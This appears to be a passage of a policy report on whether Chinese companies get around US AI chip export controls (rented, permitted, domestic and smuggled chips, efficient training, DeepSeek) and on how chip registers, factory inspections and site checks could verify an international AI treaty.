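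Some Chinese companies may have bought chips for their own data centres abroad. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) says that their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwells for months after Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS maintains that such sales needed a licence throughout.

### Buying permitted chips

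Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Most are useful mainly for simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model writes its answer. Orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a new card that complies with the export rules, have passed six million, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The largest buyers agreed to pay about $11,400 per card. The card has less than a third of a B300's memory and lacks the fast link that lets many chips work together on one model.

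The H200 is far better for training, and the United States now licenses its sale to China, but Beijing has been withholding approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. In mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing want Chinese developers to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells.

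The chips in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If Beijing let these chips in, China could lawfully replace most of the smuggled computing power.

### Using Chinese-made chips

Beijing encourages companies to use domestic chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them. BIS has little means of enforcing those rules inside China.

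Tom's Hardware puts the total supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over five million. Huawei accounts for about 1.6 million. Around a million of the total are made abroad, and the new restrictions on foundries could reduce that number.

Chip counts make domestic production look larger than it is. Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. He also says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Dividing Huawei's 1.6 million chips by those ratios gives 200,000 to 320,000 B300-equivalents, up to twice the institute's upper estimate. The sources may be counting different things, such as unfinished dies or older models. Even the highest figure for Huawei is less than 5% of the American figure.

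### Training models more cheaply

American export rules don't limit how efficiently a company trains a model. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes several ways to get more from weak chips. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Storing numbers with fewer digits saves memory and can make training up to 2.5 times faster. Developers can also split a model that is too large for one chip across many chips.

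*Distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, also saves computing. Feith considers it theft when Chinese companies do this to American models without permission. The White House described the problem in a memo in April 2026, but Feith told the Senate in June that the administration had not acted on it. A bill before Congress would help identify those responsible.

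### What would tracing reveal?

| Substitute | What records or checks can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The chips are at the declared site, with the declared owner | The tenant, unless the data centre keeps and shares accurate customer records |
| Licensed H200s | The buyer, the quantity and the results of a laboratory test | Remote users whom the buyer fails to screen |
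| Weaker permitted cards | The shipment and its first recipient | Later buyers and what they use the cards for |
| Chinese-made chips | Orders placed with foreign foundries | Production inside China |
| Cheaper training | Whatever the developer publishes | Almost everything else, because nothing is shipped |

A location check would pass every rented chip, so tracing a rental depends on the data centre's customer records.

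Published code can also reveal what hardware a developer used. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024. The code relied on a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a feature that Nvidia limits to data-centre products. Those clues narrowed the list to a few chips but couldn't distinguish a permitted H20 from a banned H100, so code alone can't prove diversion. Tencent's documentation identified the chips as H20s. Many developers don't publish their code at all.

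### What DeepSeek has confirmed

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer often cited as proof that export controls don't work, said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Chinese companies could buy that chip lawfully until October 2023. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of computing on all 2,048 chips. At the rent it assumed, $2 per chip-hour, training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The company disclosed in 2025 that it also owned some A100s, which Nvidia had sold in China before the first controls.

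The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not confirm either report when it appeared.

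In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The company did not confirm the reported trouble with Huawei's chips.

The confirmed facts show that a company with 2,048 lawfully sold chips could train a model that was very good by 2024 standards. If the unconfirmed reports are true, DeepSeek still wanted Nvidia's newest chips badly enough to use smuggled ones, and Huawei's chips were not yet an adequate replacement for training.

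### Do the substitutes defeat the controls?

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that chip export limits are futile because whenever Washington lowers them, Nvidia will sell a chip just below them, and better software will make that chip good enough. Their main evidence was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model. They credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, but by BIS's measure of processing power it has only about 15%. The lower figure makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also means Tencent needed many more chips or much more time to do the same work than it would have with H100s.

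Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rising demand feeds smuggling, that DeepSeek and others are finding ways around hardware limits, and that adopting AI widely matters as much as building the best model. It concludes that people will get around any single control and recommends adding others, including checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. It accepts evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but does not estimate by how much.

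That missing quantity is central to the argument that the controls still limit buyers. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of several of the studies described earlier, sees smuggling as a reason to enforce the controls better. The chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled amount to only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Feith adds the production figures and notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about a shortage of advanced chips. Efficient training doesn't remove that disadvantage, because American developers can apply published methods to many more chips.

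Both sides can be right, because they judge the controls by different goals. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, but they seem to have made computing scarcer and more expensive for them. How much that scarcity will matter depends on three disputed facts.

Epoch AI's central figures imply that, without smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.2 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2025. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100e to all the chips in China, including smuggled ones, gives a total of nearly 2.9 million. Losing both the smuggled and the rented chips would cut that total by almost 60%. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would make up about a third of the loss.

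The sides also disagree about domestic production. Gupta and colleagues thought Chinese chips could eventually match American ones. Feith expects the gap between Nvidia's best chips and Huawei's to widen to as much as 17 times by 2027. Huawei would then need two to three and a half times as many chips as it needs now to match the computing power of a given number of Nvidia's best chips. The production estimates for 2026 support Feith's view, though he warns that China still buys enormous amounts of foreign chipmaking equipment, which could change the outlook.

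Washington's authority to cut off rentals is also disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. The agency also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill, but it had been stalled in the Senate for more than ten months when Tom's Hardware published *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A court could find that the November rule exceeds BIS's powers, but Nvidia and its sellers can refuse customers without waiting for a ruling.

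Even if fully enforced, the rule would still allow smaller projects. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 2.7 times the computing power that the rule allows without a licence. A rented cluster just below the limit could repeat the V3 training run in about five months. The rule would be a much bigger obstacle for developers that need tens of thousands of chips, and Tencent's lease suggests that the largest Chinese companies now do.

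## Could the same tracing support an international AI agreement?

Each country sets its own export controls, and the governments of the buyers it bars have little reason to help enforce them. Some researchers want to use similar tracing for an international agreement that limits AI development. Each government that joined would declare the AI chips on its territory and admit inspectors to check them. No such agreement exists, so the evidence consists of proposals, estimates and comparisons with arms treaties.

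An agreement would also change what counts as a violation. Export controls restrict who may have a chip and where it may go. Under an agreement, a Chinese company could lawfully own an export-controlled chip if its government had declared the chip and nobody used it for banned work. An undeclared data centre would be as serious a violation in Texas as in Inner Mongolia.

### What changes when governments cooperate

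Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large AI training runs and monitors medium-sized ones.

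Under the draft, any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing starts at about 750 H100e, about 47 times the draft's limit. Governments would register each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, which would prevent the false alarms that unreported disposals cause.

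Site visits and registers would benefit most from this cooperation. A host government that had joined could no longer simply turn inspectors away, and registers would include chips that no American company sold, such as Huawei's. Local authorities could demand sales and electricity records and interview the technicians who build data centres.

Cooperation could lead some owners to declare smuggled chips. The draft suggests buying the chips from them, or letting them keep the chips in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. But declaring a smuggled chip would also expose the people who supplied it, so negotiators might have to promise not to prosecute.

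An international agreement would do little to improve other methods. Satellites can already observe a country without its permission. A seller's checks on its customer would become less useful, because the suspected violator might be a government that can give any project a respectable owner. Police can run sting operations at home, but Scher and colleagues consider them too sensitive to run across borders.

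Location checks would work better under a rule that every chip must respond to them, but they would also face a stronger opponent in a national government. A government that owns the chips can take them to a laboratory and try to extract their secret keys. In their survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments may cheat, and they consider a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. They estimate that delay-based checks are two to four years away.

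### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks:

- **Keep new chips inside the monitored system**, by following each one from the factory to a declared facility.
- **Find existing chips outside the system**, then monitor or dismantle them.
- **Stop misuse within the system**, so that declared chips don't run banned work.

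They argue that finding hidden chips will become impossible first, because a violation will need less and less computing. Both of Scher's reports use an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and fewer than 16 in six. A site with 16 chips is much harder to find than one with 10,000, and far more buildings could contain it.

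The other two tasks depend less on size. Inspectors watch a declared chip the same way whether a violation takes 100 chips or 100,000, and as a last resort they can have the facility's power cut off. New chips come from a few known factories, which governments could order to stop production. Both tasks would cost more as the limit fell, because more people could break the rules, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no size at which either would fail.

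Their argument covers only technical feasibility, and they acknowledge that law, commerce and sovereignty may cause problems sooner than the technical limits do.

The draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient AI to slow the fall in the computing power AI needs. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These restrictions would be hard to enforce because ideas don't require a building or power supply.

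### How many chips could already be hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to owners in China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

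The figure of one million is a judgment, and many of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is, as the allegations about Company-1 illustrate. A government could also take chips from a well-known company for a secret project, so some of the 15.7 million could be hidden. A separate Epoch project, which looked only for large sites, located facilities with about 15% of the world's chips, or three million.

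Even a small loss would matter. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is 202,000, enough to fill 20 sites with 10,000 chips each. If they were all B200s, they would have the computing power of about 50 sites with 10,000 H100s each. A million missing chips would fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI's median estimate of past diversion to China is 466,000 chips, more than twice the 1% loss.

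Hidden sites could also work together. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They expect such *distributed training* to become practical at an extra cost that a government could afford, such as 30%. The 1% loss would be enough to fill 40 such data centres.

Scher and colleagues argue that the existing stock of chips needs tracking, even though some people say new production will soon make it a small share of the total. They say the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. The hidden chips would also last for years. At the fault rate of about 0.45% a year from the American supercomputing centre described earlier, almost 98% would still work after five years. They would be slow by then, but better training methods could make up for it.

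### What is visible from outside?

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the combination stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

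The table combines those descriptions with the draft treaty's limit. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The table's times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed for 8-bit numbers.

| Size of site (H100e) | Approximate power | Can satellites identify it? | Time to reach the draft's training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
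| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, unless someone has hidden it well | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless someone has hidden it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | No | 4 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | No | 2 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the training limit in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably miss the site. Each of the 5,000-chip data centres in the distributed example would draw about 6 megawatts, which is also below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

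The 10-megawatt limit comes from one open-source analysis. Its software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape detection if a government concealed them.

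Electricity records can help find data centres, but a site drawing 10 megawatts could also be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit sites with very high consumption, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment who their customers are. A secret project would then have to hide its purchases of that equipment as well as its chips. But the paper concedes that inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded site that is underwater or otherwise concealed. Whistleblowers might be the best hope, since even a small data centre needs people to build and run it. They would take a much greater risk by exposing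 a state project than by reporting a smuggler.

### Why factories are easier to watch

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips and their production, and searching for hidden data centres as a supplement. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so inspecting them all would waste effort and meet strong resistance.

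A chip plant is also hard to hide or replace. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor chips from the production of the processor and memory dies through packaging, testing and installation in a declared data centre. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

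The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and, in some cases, x-ray them. A missile is easy to recognise by its size, but a truck full of AI chips looks much like one full of phone chips. Chip inspectors would therefore need access to the production process, and the draft leaves the details to a later annex.

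Most of the critical plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which could not easily join a treaty as a separate state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for advanced AI chips infeasible today and for the next few years. If simpler chips became good enough to violate an agreement, a secret plant would become more realistic, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

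A known plant that under-reports its output is a more immediate worry. If Huawei's factories left 1% of this year's roughly 1.6 million AI chips out of their reports, about 16,000 would be missing from the register. Inspectors could compare the number of finished chips with the wafers and memory the plant used. But they would have to allow for dies that fail, and a dishonest plant could exaggerate its failures.

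The advantage of having so few factories may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a pessimistic case in which new factories and distributed training weaken that advantage by about 2032. It also estimates that the most secure monitoring hardware would take at least six to eight years to develop and deploy. On that timetable, the hardware could arrive after governments have lost much of their power to require it.

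### From a survey of methods to a treaty

Scher and Thiergart's survey describes options governments could use, and the later draft treaty adopts some of them. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both, so the inclusion of an option in the draft does not independently support the survey's rating of it.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of when it could be ready | Use in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
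| Chip register | Within a year | Due 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Within a year | Continuous access from the start |
| Tamper-evident hardware | One to five years | Could later reduce the need for inspectors |
| Delay-based location checks | Two to four years | No direct role; other location software is a supplement |

The draft relies at first on methods that need people on site because the technical substitutes aren't ready. The survey doesn't settle how small a cluster inspectors must monitor. The draft sets the limit at 16 H100e because few individuals own that many chips and they would take two years to reach the banned amount of training. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of 1,000 might be hard to find and those below 100 could be quite difficult. Their limit would work for owners who report honestly, but inspectors could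 not reliably enforce it against a government that wanted to cheat.

The draft's deadlines also conflict. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for those with fewer than 100 H100e. Two years is more realistic, though it would give a dishonest government more time to hide its chips.

A complete register of chips would still not show what they were doing. One proposed check is to record each computing job and rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Building such a data centre would be difficult because each side would fear that the other could steal its AI models there.

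Another option is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only existing network equipment, cameras and inspections. The limit would also slow some permitted work, such as processing video.

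Software can also try to recognise training from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a test with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless call this task solvable, because inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing can have it shut down. But they can do so only if the data centre's government agrees. A government that refuses has in effect left the treaty, and the other members must rely on sanctions or stronger measures.

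### Would governments let inspectors in?

Rival governments have agreed to intrusive inspections before. The first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons involved hundreds of site visits. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but its system took decades to build. Unlike chips, nuclear material also gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up.

Governments would share companies' worries about secrecy, and an inspector might also learn how a country's best models work. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on that exception, but it would weaken the checks at military sites, where other parties would most suspect a secret project.

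The draft also considers chips that the treaty's governing council could switch off remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that countries that import chips would resist remote shutdown because it would give the few countries that produce chips control over everyone else's computing. A treaty could require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

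The draft's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would approve *challenge inspections*, which are visits to sites that another party finds suspicious. The article creating the council requires all members to agree before the council takes any new action. Read on its own, that article would let either government block a visit to its own territory. Negotiators could fix this by letting inspections go ahead unless most parties objected, but the two governments might then refuse to sign.

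Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty did not exist in 2025. They propose starting with voluntary disclosures of large data centres, then having the United States and China run joint trials of the checks. Those trials could measure how many deliberately hidden chips each side's inspectors found, which would be far less risky than finding out after a treaty had taken effect.
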